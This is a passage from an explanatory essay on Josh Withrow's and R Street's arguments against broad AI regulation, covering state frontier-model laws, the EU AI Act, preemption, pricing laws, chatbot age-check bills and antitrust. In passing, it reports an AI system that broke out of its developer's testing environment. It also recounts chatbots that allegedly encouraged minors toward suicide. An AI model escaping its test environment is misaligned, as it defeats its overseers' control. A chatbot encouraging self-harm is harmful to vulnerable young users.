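# Josh Withrow's case against broad AI regulation

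## Who Josh Withrow is and which AI rules he is arguing about

Josh Withrow is a resident fellow in technology and innovation at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. He writes mostly about antitrust law and legislators' and agencies' attempts to regulate technology companies. He argues that broad new AI rules would hurt consumers and weaken American companies against China, and that government should instead act against specific violations of the law. Some of the rules he is arguing about are in force, and others are still proposals. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable AI models, and the European Union is still phasing in a much broader law. Since 2025, the debate in Washington has largely been about whether the federal government should override the states.

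Withrow came to the subject from legislative politics. His degrees are in classics, history and medieval studies. Before he became director of public policy at Free the People, a libertarian group, he managed legislative affairs at FreedomWorks, a conservative advocacy group, according to Free the People's biography, *Josh Withrow*. At FreedomWorks he ran the scorecard that graded members of Congress, choosing which votes to count and how heavily. He later directed technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. He joined R Street in February 2022, according to *Josh Withrow is joining the R Street Institute* (Withrow, 2022), a notice that first ran in Politico Playbook. Antitrust is the only field of law listed among his subjects in *Josh Withrow*, a speaker profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). His stated goal in antitrust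 is to promote free markets as the better route to competition and innovation.

R Street divides its work the same way. On November 4, 2026, the day after midterm elections that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, its technology scholars published individually signed forecasts in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow, wrote the entry on AI governance. He expects the new Congress to prefer investigations and subpoenas to a comprehensive AI law, and the states to keep adding rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing. Withrow's entry begins with antitrust. It discusses AI because worry about AI has renewed calls from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and others for antitrust enforcement against large technology companies. Withrow expects hearings in Congress to lay the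 groundwork for such cases.

Thierer wrote most of R Street's work on whether government should license AI models. Withrow writes about competition, prices, online speech and the division of power between Washington and the states, so readers have to infer his general view of AI regulation from those pieces.

### Two defaults for a new technology

Much of the disagreement is about what to do before anyone knows how dangerous a new product is. *Permissionless innovation* is the view that government should restrict new technology only when someone shows a concrete harm. *Precautionary regulation* restricts a technology until its developer shows that it is safe enough.

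*Ex ante* rules set duties before a product causes harm, while *ex post* enforcement punishes harm or compensates for it afterwards.

Suppose a woman bakes cakes at home and wants to sell them. If the city takes the permissionless view, she can start tomorrow and faces only ex post enforcement, meaning that the customer can sue her or the city can fine her if a cake makes somebody ill. If the city takes the precautionary view, she may not sell anything until an inspector has approved her kitchen. This is *licensing*, the strictest kind of ex ante rule. The city could also let her open without approval but require her to list nuts and eggs on the label. That requirement is still ex ante, because it applies before anyone falls ill.

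Inspection burdens every baker, including the careful ones, and makes some give up before they start. The lawsuit comes only after someone is ill, and it helps only if the customer can trace the illness to the cake and the baker can afford to pay. The two sides disagree mostly about how these drawbacks compare for AI. The label belongs in the comparison too, because the state laws on frontier models look much more like a label than a kitchen inspection.

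### Frontier-model laws in three states

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California tried to regulate such models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

The first to become law was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Tran (2025) described it in *Governing Frontier AI* as the first US state law to regulate advanced AI systems. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), the law requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report incidents, and it protects employees who blow the whistle. It addresses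 very large harms. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the law's threshold for a "catastrophic risk" as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damages, which a chatbot giving one customer bad financial advice would fall well short of.

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a small website that follows state legislation. Large developers must publish safety plans, report catastrophic incidents to the state, and submit to oversight by New York's Department of Financial Services.

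In June 2026 an Illinois bill, SB 315, was on Governor JB Pritzker's desk. Fortune (2026) reported that it borrowed from the California and New York laws but added an independent auditor to check whether a developer complies with its own policies. The audits begin in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, an overview by the startup lobbying group Engine. OpenAI had opposed similar efforts but endorsed this one, calling it a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states in effect set the rule for the country. Engine is more critical, and argues that rules on the biggest models still affect the startups that build products on top of them.

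By October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, counted all three laws as enacted and described them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each law requires a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, but none makes it wait for a license. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on this model and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that follow it. Much still depends on how officials apply the laws. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

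If "broad" regulation means a single law covering AI across the whole economy, the nearest American example was probably Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which set duties for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act, and the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based on notices to the public, on May 14, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

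### The EU AI Act

The European Union chose the broad approach and kept it, though it has delayed the most demanding part. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk:

- It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring.
- It allows "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone should get credit, but with heavy duties.
- It requires disclosure for some others, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
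- It leaves everything else, which is most AI software, nearly untouched.

Separate duties apply to the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

The high-risk tier most resembles the kitchen inspection. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, arrange for human oversight, and have the system assessed for compliance with the law. In many cases the provider does this assessment itself, so the comparison with licensing is imperfect even here.

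These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk tier, so any costs cited for it in December 2026 are either forecasts or the expense of preparing.

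### Attempts at federal preemption

*Federal preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The first serious attempt to apply it to AI was a moratorium in a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on July 1, 2025. Supporters of such a moratorium often call it a *learning period*, meaning several years without new state rules while lawmakers study the technology.

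Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating preemption language. This time they wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, but Congress passed the bill without it.

President Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband grant program. The order relies on lawsuits and money because a president cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, made this point in an op-ed within days, according to Broadband Breakfast. States kept legislating. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator who sponsored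 the Illinois bill, dismissed the president's threat, Fortune reported.

The FTC also tried to bypass Congress. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, a federal law can override a state law even when Congress never mentioned the states. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The dispute is over whether an agency can preempt state AI laws by interpreting an older statute, when Congress has so far declined to preempt them itself.

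In 2026, talks in Congress have moved away from a moratorium alone and toward a deal in which states give up some power and Washington adopts its own rules. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper judged that the draft could override all three state frontier laws.

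On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The bill would stop states from putting new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for companies that deploy AI, and their protections for minors. LegiScan's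 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day.

The Senate's version would have given Washington much more power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would override state AI laws. It would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge such a decision in federal court. This is an awkward bargain for opponents of broad regulation. They would get one national rule in place of many, but a power to block releases comes close to licensing and goes further than anything in the three state laws.

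The talks stalled before the election. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January.

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, and the debate had shifted against those who want one. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast. Under a floor, federal law replaces weaker state laws and applies where a state has none, but more protective state laws survive. A developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law on top of the federal one, which is much of what preemption's supporters wanted to end. The president does support them. In *The New Congress Has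 a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill from the new Congress will have to survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation.

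## Withrow's own arguments on existing law, vague rules, speech and China

Five R Street pieces from 2026 carry Withrow's name and deal with AI in some way:

- June 11: in *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), he and Thierer reject a rumored deal that would have traded online safety bills for preemption of state AI laws.
- June 16: *Mornings with Brian Haldane* (2026) summarizes his radio interview about an antitrust bill and its effect on AI products.
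- June 29: in *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* (2026), he criticizes a package of child-safety bills, one of which covers AI chatbots.
- October 15: in *Consumers May Emerge as Collateral Damage when Lawmakers Target Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), he criticizes state laws on pricing software.
- November 4: he wrote the antitrust entry in R Street's midterm forecasts.

Withrow usually writes about one bill at a time, and he appears to have signed nothing on licensing, the EU AI Act, or whether existing law is enough for AI in general. Thierer made that general argument in testimony to a House committee, saying that existing laws, regulations and court-based standards can already address AI harms.

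R Street published two other relevant essays, on antitrust (July 2025) and chatbots for minors (April 2026). It is unconfirmed whether Withrow wrote them, so their arguments are best credited to R Street. The antitrust essay is probably close to his own view, since his November entry links to it.

### Laws on pricing software

*Personalized pricing* means using data about a customer to set that customer's price. Critics call it surveillance pricing, and several dozen states considered bills on it in 2026. In his October essay, Withrow traces these bills to inflation. He says households are struggling to afford basic goods, and politicians have decided that software is partly to blame. He thinks politicians are legislating against worst cases that are "(so far) more imaginary than real," and that customers will lose discounts as a result.

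Withrow puts much of the blame on definitions. *Algorithmic pricing* can mean any automated calculation that changes a price. *Dynamic pricing* means adjusting prices as economic conditions change, often in real time, and doesn't require data about the buyer. If a legislature confuses these with personalized pricing, its law may cover ordinary business practices that nobody complained about.

People who want stricter rules accept much of this. In *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, complains that people use pricing terms loosely and that some laws have called surveillance pricing "dynamic pricing". It hopes a shared vocabulary will make the harms easier to legislate against. Loose wording is a reason to redraft a bill, but Withrow needs a further argument to show that no bill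 would be worth passing.

Withrow quotes an analyst who could not tell whether California's AB 325, a 2025 law restricting "common pricing algorithms," accidentally regulates nearly every market transaction. New York requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set a price. Its legislature has also passed an outright ban, which had stalled when Withrow wrote. Connecticut enacted a ban, and New Jersey and Maryland limited theirs to grocery retailers and food delivery. Colorado's legislature passed a ban, but Governor Polis vetoed it, saying it might discourage "perfectly acceptable uses of technology," including discounts that fell just outside the bill's definition of an acceptable discount. Withrow sees this flaw in all of these bills, although he grants that most of the 2026 bills are narrower than California's and at least try to spare practices that help consumers.

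AB 325 is an odd example to lead with. As Center Forward notes, it amends the state's antitrust law. It is aimed at pricing tools that competitors share, because landlords who all follow one program's recommendations can end up fixing rents without ever meeting. A single shop that uses its own software to charge two customers different prices raises a different problem. The bill may well be vague, but that tells us little about bans on personalized pricing. (In an essay about loose terms, Withrow also calls the bill "the Cartwright Act," which is the name of the much older statute it amends.)

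Critics dispute his claim that the harms are mostly imaginary. EPIC's *(Maryland) H.B. 895*, testimony in favor of Maryland's bill, treats the practices as already harmful. In one well-known case, the grocery delivery company Instacart ran experiments that showed shoppers different prices for the same groceries. The price differences were real, but the experiments do not show that personal data determined who saw which price, and Instacart said it had not used any. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, takes a middle position in *Data-Driven Pricing* (2026). It reports that companies often use these methods to attract or reward customers, but that the same methods could produce individual prices that people find unfair, or unintended gaps between groups.

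### A $10 item under three kinds of rule

Suppose a shop pays $6 for an item and normally sells it for $10. Its software offers the item at $8 to a customer who has not bought anything for months, and at $12 to a customer whose searches suggest that she needs it today. Suppose also that these prices are the most each would pay, and that a third customer, about whom the shop knows nothing useful, would pay up to the normal $10. All three buy, and the shop makes $2, $6 and $4, or $12 altogether.

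A broad ban forbids any price based on personal data, so the shop has to choose one price. It charges $10, which brings in two sales and an $8 profit. It would make only $6 by selling three items at $8 or one at $12. The hurried customer saves $2, but the lapsed customer, who is the collateral damage in Withrow's title, buys nothing.

A narrow ban might forbid personalized increases but allow personalized discounts, so the hurried customer would pay the normal $10 and the lapsed one would keep his $8 offer. The shop could get around this by raising its normal price to $12. If it then took $2 off for the ordinary customer and $4 off for the lapsed one, all three would pay what they paid before the ban. Legislators can close this loophole by listing the discounts they allow, such as those for students, seniors and loyalty members, but the list may leave out offers to lapsed customers, which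 is the problem Polis described. A ban can also be narrow because it covers only some sellers, as Maryland's does. That would protect the hurried customer if she were buying baby formula from a grocer, but not a phone charger from an electronics store.

A disclosure rule leaves all three prices unchanged and adds a label. New York's label reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." According to the National Law Review, only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule. She must first send a cease-and-desist notice, and can then seek up to $1,000 per violation. The law has survived a challenge from industry groups. In the example, the lapsed customer who gets a bargain and the hurried one who pays extra would see the same label, and neither would learn that the normal price is $10.

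People on both sides criticize such labels. In *The FTC's Personalized Pricing Disclosures Would Cost Consumers Their Discounts* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology companies, gives the example of a diner that had to print a warning next to its senior discount. It worries that companies would drop the discount to avoid the warning. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that a label alone leaves surveillance pricing in place. It wants limits on how businesses use personal data and more control for customers.

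The best argument for banning personalized prices is that the shop takes all the value a sale creates, meaning the difference between what the item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the shop. In the example, personalized prices create a total of $12 of value over three sales. A single $10 price creates only $10 because one person goes without, but it lets the hurried customer keep $2 of that value.

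Witnesses at a Senate hearing in August 2026 argued that AI is bringing real markets closer to this. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, describes companies trying to capture the "full extent of each consumer's individual willingness to pay." It argues that mergers have made this easier because customers have few alternatives when there are only four major airlines and three major cellphone companies. Hepner (2026) accepts student and senior discounts as an old and genuine kind of price discrimination, but argues that companies now go well beyond them. He cites an airline executive who called being able to offer each customer the right price at the right time the "Holy Grail" of pricing. Hedges (2026) welcomes AI in general but objects that platforms have collected and sold data about their users for two decades.

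Withrow would probably reply, though this is an inference, that shops cannot guess nearly that well and that a rival could offer the hurried customer the item for $11. He might add that the law already covers the worst cases. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, makes that last argument explicitly. It wants regulators to rigorously enforce existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and deception, and Congress to pass a federal privacy law.

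Existing law would cover a shop that lied about its normal price or charged more to customers of a particular race. It is much less clear that it would cover a shop that openly charged $12 to someone in a hurry. The FTC is now testing this. In August 2026 it warned that personalized pricing could violate consumer law (CBS News, *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*, 2026), and it asked for comments on a policy statement about how it would enforce that law. CCIA's complaint about labels is a response to this proposal, which Withrow lists in his essay among the developments that worry him. So leaving the matter to existing law may not avoid new duties, because an agency can interpret an old statute to impose them.

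### Age checks and speech

Withrow's main objection to child-safety bills is that they push companies to check every user's age. The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June 2026, combines parts of nearly a dozen bills. One part requires platforms to turn off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and direct messages by default for anyone the platform "knows or should have known" is a minor. A platform that does not know its users' ages can either turn these features off for everyone or find out who is a minor. A clause in the bill states that it does not require age verification, but Withrow expects companies afraid of lawsuits to verify ages anyway.

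He sees the same pressure on AI companies in the SAFE Bots Act, the part of the package that covers chatbots. Even if the FTC let companies estimate a user's age, those without enough data for a good estimate would have to collect more, or skip estimation and require face scans or identity documents. But he credits House Republicans with removing a "duty of care" that he thinks would have forced platforms to take down lawful speech, and he likes the package's provisions for studying how to keep young people safe online.

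The GUARD Act, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, explicitly requires age checks. It would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. In *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, published in April 2026, R Street objected that the bill ruled out estimating ages or taking users at their word, so every user, including adults, would have to submit to something like a face scan or upload a government ID. R Street also argued that the bill is unconstitutional. Courts have mostly struck down blanket age checks except for things like adult websites, and the bill would block minors from much protected speech when less restrictive measures are available.

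Finally, R Street objects that the decision belongs to parents. It prefers the AWARE Act, which would have the FTC produce educational material about companion chatbots, and an Idaho law that directs schools to set guidelines for teaching students about generative AI. It also cites a Pew survey in which most American teenagers said they use chatbots, and more reported a good effect on their lives than a bad one. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) supports this argument by pointing out that the bill has no provision for parents to consent to their child using a companion.

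The senators behind the bill begin their case with individual children. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after spending hours a day with a chatbot that told him to "come home" in their last conversation. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after obsessively using ChatGPT, which his parents say had discussed suicide methods with him. The sponsors argue that chatbots have encouraged some minors to kill themselves and drawn others into sexual exchanges. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Companies could face fines of up to $100,000 per violation.

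R Street concedes that these cases are sobering, but complains that supporters of bans look only at a few worst cases. Withrow makes a similar complaint about pricing, where it is more convincing. The harms in these cases are real. Parental choice is also a weaker safeguard here than R Street suggests, since it works only if parents know what the chatbot is telling their child.

The objections about breadth had some effect. Lawmakers later narrowed the bill, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The earlier version could have covered nearly every chatbot or AI search tool, while the new one focuses on systems that simulate emotional or personal relationships. EFF still opposes it over its effects on privacy, speech and parental choice. Adults who want to use an AI companion would still have to prove their age, so R Street's objection to age checks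 still applies, though to fewer people.

### Antitrust, Xerox and China

The argument about China comes mainly from the July 2025 antitrust essay. The White House had just published an AI Action Plan that promised American leadership. R Street Institute pointed out that the government was suing several of the companies it expected to provide that leadership. The Justice Department had two cases against Google and one against Apple. The FTC was trying to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, was suing Amazon, and was investigating Microsoft.

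R Street's case against breaking up these companies begins with the cost of advanced AI, which takes enormous amounts of data, computing power and energy. The companies with the most capital are best able to pay for them. The largest had committed $320 billion to AI for 2025 alone. They also buy startups, which gives venture capitalists a way to get their money back, and invest in young AI companies that may one day displace them.

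The essay then borrows an example from Rob Atkinson, ITIF's president. Xerox pioneered the modern office copier, but in this account a long antitrust case paralyzed the company, and the outcome let Japanese rivals take its market. If the government now weakens Google or Meta, China could benefit. R Street worries about the military uses of AI, and also that if the developed world ends up using Chinese AI, it could import the Chinese government's values of "state censorship and social control."

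The Xerox example is awkward for R Street because the essay says the case lowered prices for American consumers, and elsewhere it criticizes antitrust enforcers for neglecting consumer welfare. By that standard the case was a success. It was a failure only if keeping an American company dominant matters more than what Americans pay for copies. There may be good reasons to think so about AI, given its military uses, but that would mean judging antitrust enforcement by something other than consumer welfare.

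The argument about China also needs more support. Judging how close Chinese companies are to American ones requires evidence about chips and models. Even if they are very close, R Street would have to show that a particular remedy would slow American AI down. It is not obvious that Meta would train worse models without Instagram, though it would have less advertising money to spend on them.

Two months later, Gail Slater, who then led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition* that antitrust helps AI. She pointed to the judgment against Google that month. A court had found that Google illegally monopolized search, and the judge ordered it to share some of its data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, and to supply them with search results. People's queries help a search engine improve, and a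 better engine attracts more queries, so a newcomer without that data struggles to catch up. Slater said the remedies were already laying the foundation for a more competitive AI industry.

This was a prediction about a case her own division had brought. She made it within weeks of the ruling, before any rival had built anything with the data. Still, the ruling counts somewhat against R Street's fears. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, so the case gave competitors a way into the market without the breakup the essay had warned about.

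### Violations and size

This position contains a tension, because the alternative to broad new rules is supposed to be enforcement of existing law, and antitrust is existing law. The Sherman Act, on which the Google cases rest, dates from 1890. Slater defends antitrust with the argument that opponents of AI regulation usually make. She compares regulation to a sledgehammer because it imposes rules on a whole industry in advance, and antitrust to a scalpel because it acts after the fact against specific conduct by specific companies.

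R Street responds that enforcement should address "particular violations of antitrust law" and leave "bigness" alone. Withrow makes the point himself in R Street Institute's *Trump can make Big Tech great again*, where he says that the populist conservatives' antitrust movement and Lina Khan share the logic that "big is bad," and that this leads both to a similar policy outcome.

American law makes much the same distinction. A company may hold a monopoly that it won by making a better product, but it may not get or keep one by shutting out rivals. A search company can break the law by paying phone makers to make its search engine the default, but not just by having most of the world's searches.

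R Street's distinction is more useful for deciding whether a company broke the law than for choosing a remedy. R Street complained that the remedies sought against Google went far beyond the practices at issue. Slater believes Google gained its data advantage through years of illegal conduct, and would keep that advantage if a court only stopped the conduct. If she is right, some of Google's size results from the violation and a remedy has to address it, but R Street's distinction doesn't help determine how much.

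Withrow's opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act is easier to reconcile with his reliance on existing law, because that bill would change the law. It would impose the kind of ex ante rules he usually opposes, barring platforms above certain size thresholds from favoring their own products, which might affect Google Maps in search results or Amazon's own brands. In the June radio interview, he warned that this could make familiar services less convenient and hurt small sellers and app developers that depend on the platforms. He added that the bill predates the recent surge in generative AI, and that similar rules in Europe's Digital Markets Act have delayed some AI features there.

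His views on antitrust also affect how convincing his likely answer on pricing is. Competition can stop a shop from charging the hurried customer $12 only if the shop has a competitor. Groundwork Collaborative blames mergers for the lack of competitors, while R Street's antitrust essay describes acquisitions by large companies as a useful way for startup investors to cash out. Both could be right about different markets, since buying a small AI company is not the same as merging two airlines. But the less willing Withrow is to see antitrust law used, the more his answer depends on competitors appearing without it.

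## How his position compares with Adam Thierer's on licensing, the EU and preemption

Unlike Withrow, Adam Thierer starts from a general theory of technology policy and applies it to each bill. His model is the early internet. In March 2024, he testified to a House subcommittee that Congress and the Clinton administration had let digital technology be "born free," which is the same idea as permissionless innovation.

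He wants the same default for AI. Legislators should judge what an AI system does, not how its developer built it, and should not require every system to be able to explain its decisions. They should handle driverless cars, data privacy and other subjects separately, because one enormous AI bill would probably fail. Before creating a new regulator, they should check what the government's 436 departments can already do, and give the ones that fight fraud more money or training if they need it.

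### Licensing and a ban on superintelligence

Thierer describes the precautionary attitude as "guilty until proven innocent." In 2024 he applied the phrase to President Biden's executive order on AI, which set up no licensing system. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he applied it to European technology regulation in general. The phrase describes licensing better than it describes most of the rules he opposes, such as state frontier laws that require no approval.

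His practical objections concern compliance and enforcement. He expects heavy requirements to protect incumbents, because big companies have compliance teams while some startups don't have a lawyer. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he also thinks stopping people from training frontier models without a permit would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubts that China would follow the same rules.

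The argument about startups is weakest for frontier models, since very few startups could afford to train one. The argument about surveillance depends on how powerful a model must be before it needs a license. The largest training runs need huge data centers, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could monitor those without monitoring everybody. But as computing gets cheaper, a threshold that covers five companies today may cover hundreds in a few years. The government would then have to monitor far more people or let them train models that once needed a license.

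By October 2026 the Trump administration had a framework that Conner (2026) described as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

Thierer has opposed government control from either party. R Street quoted him in *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), where he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the government's "escalation" against Anthropic, addressing people who dislike the company's regulatory strategy. The same month, in R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies. He also rejected the government acquiring shares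 in AI companies, an idea Trump officials had reportedly discussed with them. He would rather have broad taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, aimed at AI far more capable than people. The bill would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain violations, and require the administration to seek international agreements on AI safety. Thierer had already rejected the idea of such a department, writing that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution and needs no Department of AI now. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* repeats that line.

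He and Nicholas Thielman answered the bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Their economic argument begins with the investment at stake, a projected $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, because he wants AI companies' returns to fund public programs while his bill would shrink those returns, and they suggest his real aim may be control.

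That last argument is weak, because someone can consistently want to ban the most dangerous systems and tax the profits from the rest. The investment figure is more relevant, but it measures what a pause would cost, and the bill's supporters would accept that cost if they are right about the danger. An opponent has to argue either that the danger is small or that a pause would not reduce it. Thierer's doubt about China is an argument of the second kind. If China ignored a pause, the danger could remain and America could lose its lead. This objection is better than the one about Sanders's motives, and its strength depends on whether the international agreements in the bill are achievable.

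### Brussels, Sacramento and a pause on new rules

In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, delivered to another House subcommittee in May 2025, Thierer said two forces threatened to squeeze American AI companies. The first, the "Brussels Effect", is the influence of EU rules outside Europe. A company that sells everywhere often finds it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than a separate one for Europeans. The second, which he calls the "Sacramento Effect", is excessive state and local regulation at home, with California the most influential source. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months. Thierer asked the subcommittee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions and requirements.

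This combines two conflicting complaints. Companies would face a patchwork if fifty states wrote inconsistent rules, but a single standard, though perhaps a bad one, if every state followed California. The complaint about a single standard better fits the laws on frontier models, since New York and Illinois have largely copied California's approach. Counting bills also makes the patchwork look worse than it is, because most bills never become law.

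Thierer's evidence about Europe has a different weakness. He blames regulation for the continent's shortage of large technology companies, but that shortage is much older than the EU AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply. He is predicting that the AI Act will do what he believes earlier European rules did. He also told Congress to address both the EU and California, but the remedy he proposed deals only with California.

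That remedy is the learning-period moratorium, which Thierer first proposed in 2024 and explained more fully in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). He would prefer Congress to preempt state laws outright, but he doubted that it could agree on a national policy to replace them, and a pause requires less agreement.

The proposal would pause certain new AI-specific rules at the federal, state and local levels. At a minimum, states could not regulate the power or capabilities of frontier models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Thierer also wanted Congress to consider pausing laws on AI discrimination, like Colorado's. The version the House passed in May 2025 restricted only states and localities.

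Thierer did not say how many years a pause on AI rules should last. The House chose ten, and he supported its version. His two precedents suggest that such pauses last a long time. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that held back federal rules on commercial human spaceflight does not expire until 2028. Thierer cites both as successes because the industries grew, but neither looks much like a pause of a few years for study. A ten-year pause that began in 2025 would have run until 2035, a very long time for a technology that changes every few months.

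Much existing law would still apply during the pause:

- Regulators could enforce laws on consumer protection, civil rights and product recalls.
- People could sue over defective products or under the common law, meaning the rules that judges have developed case by case.
- States could pass technology-neutral laws, which treat AI like anything else, if these did not interfere with interstate commerce in AI.
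- Congress could add national AI rules.

Thierer cites a joint statement from the heads of four federal agencies, including Lina Khan, as evidence that existing law covers AI.

It is less clear how anyone would learn much during the learning period. The state frontier laws require developers to report serious incidents, and lawmakers would need that kind of information to decide whether to regulate. If a moratorium stopped those laws, lawmakers would have to rely on lawsuits, the press and whatever companies chose to tell them.

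After the Senate removed the moratorium, Thierer proposed a more selective plan in his September 2025 testimony. Congress would bar states from regulating frontier models and leave those to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. States could not require audits or impact assessments meant to catch bias before a system is used, but they could still punish harmful uses. He also conceded that Congress could consider "light-touch" rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. A federal transparency law could look a lot like SB 53, so part of his disagreement with California is about whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

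### What he would use instead of Connecticut's bill

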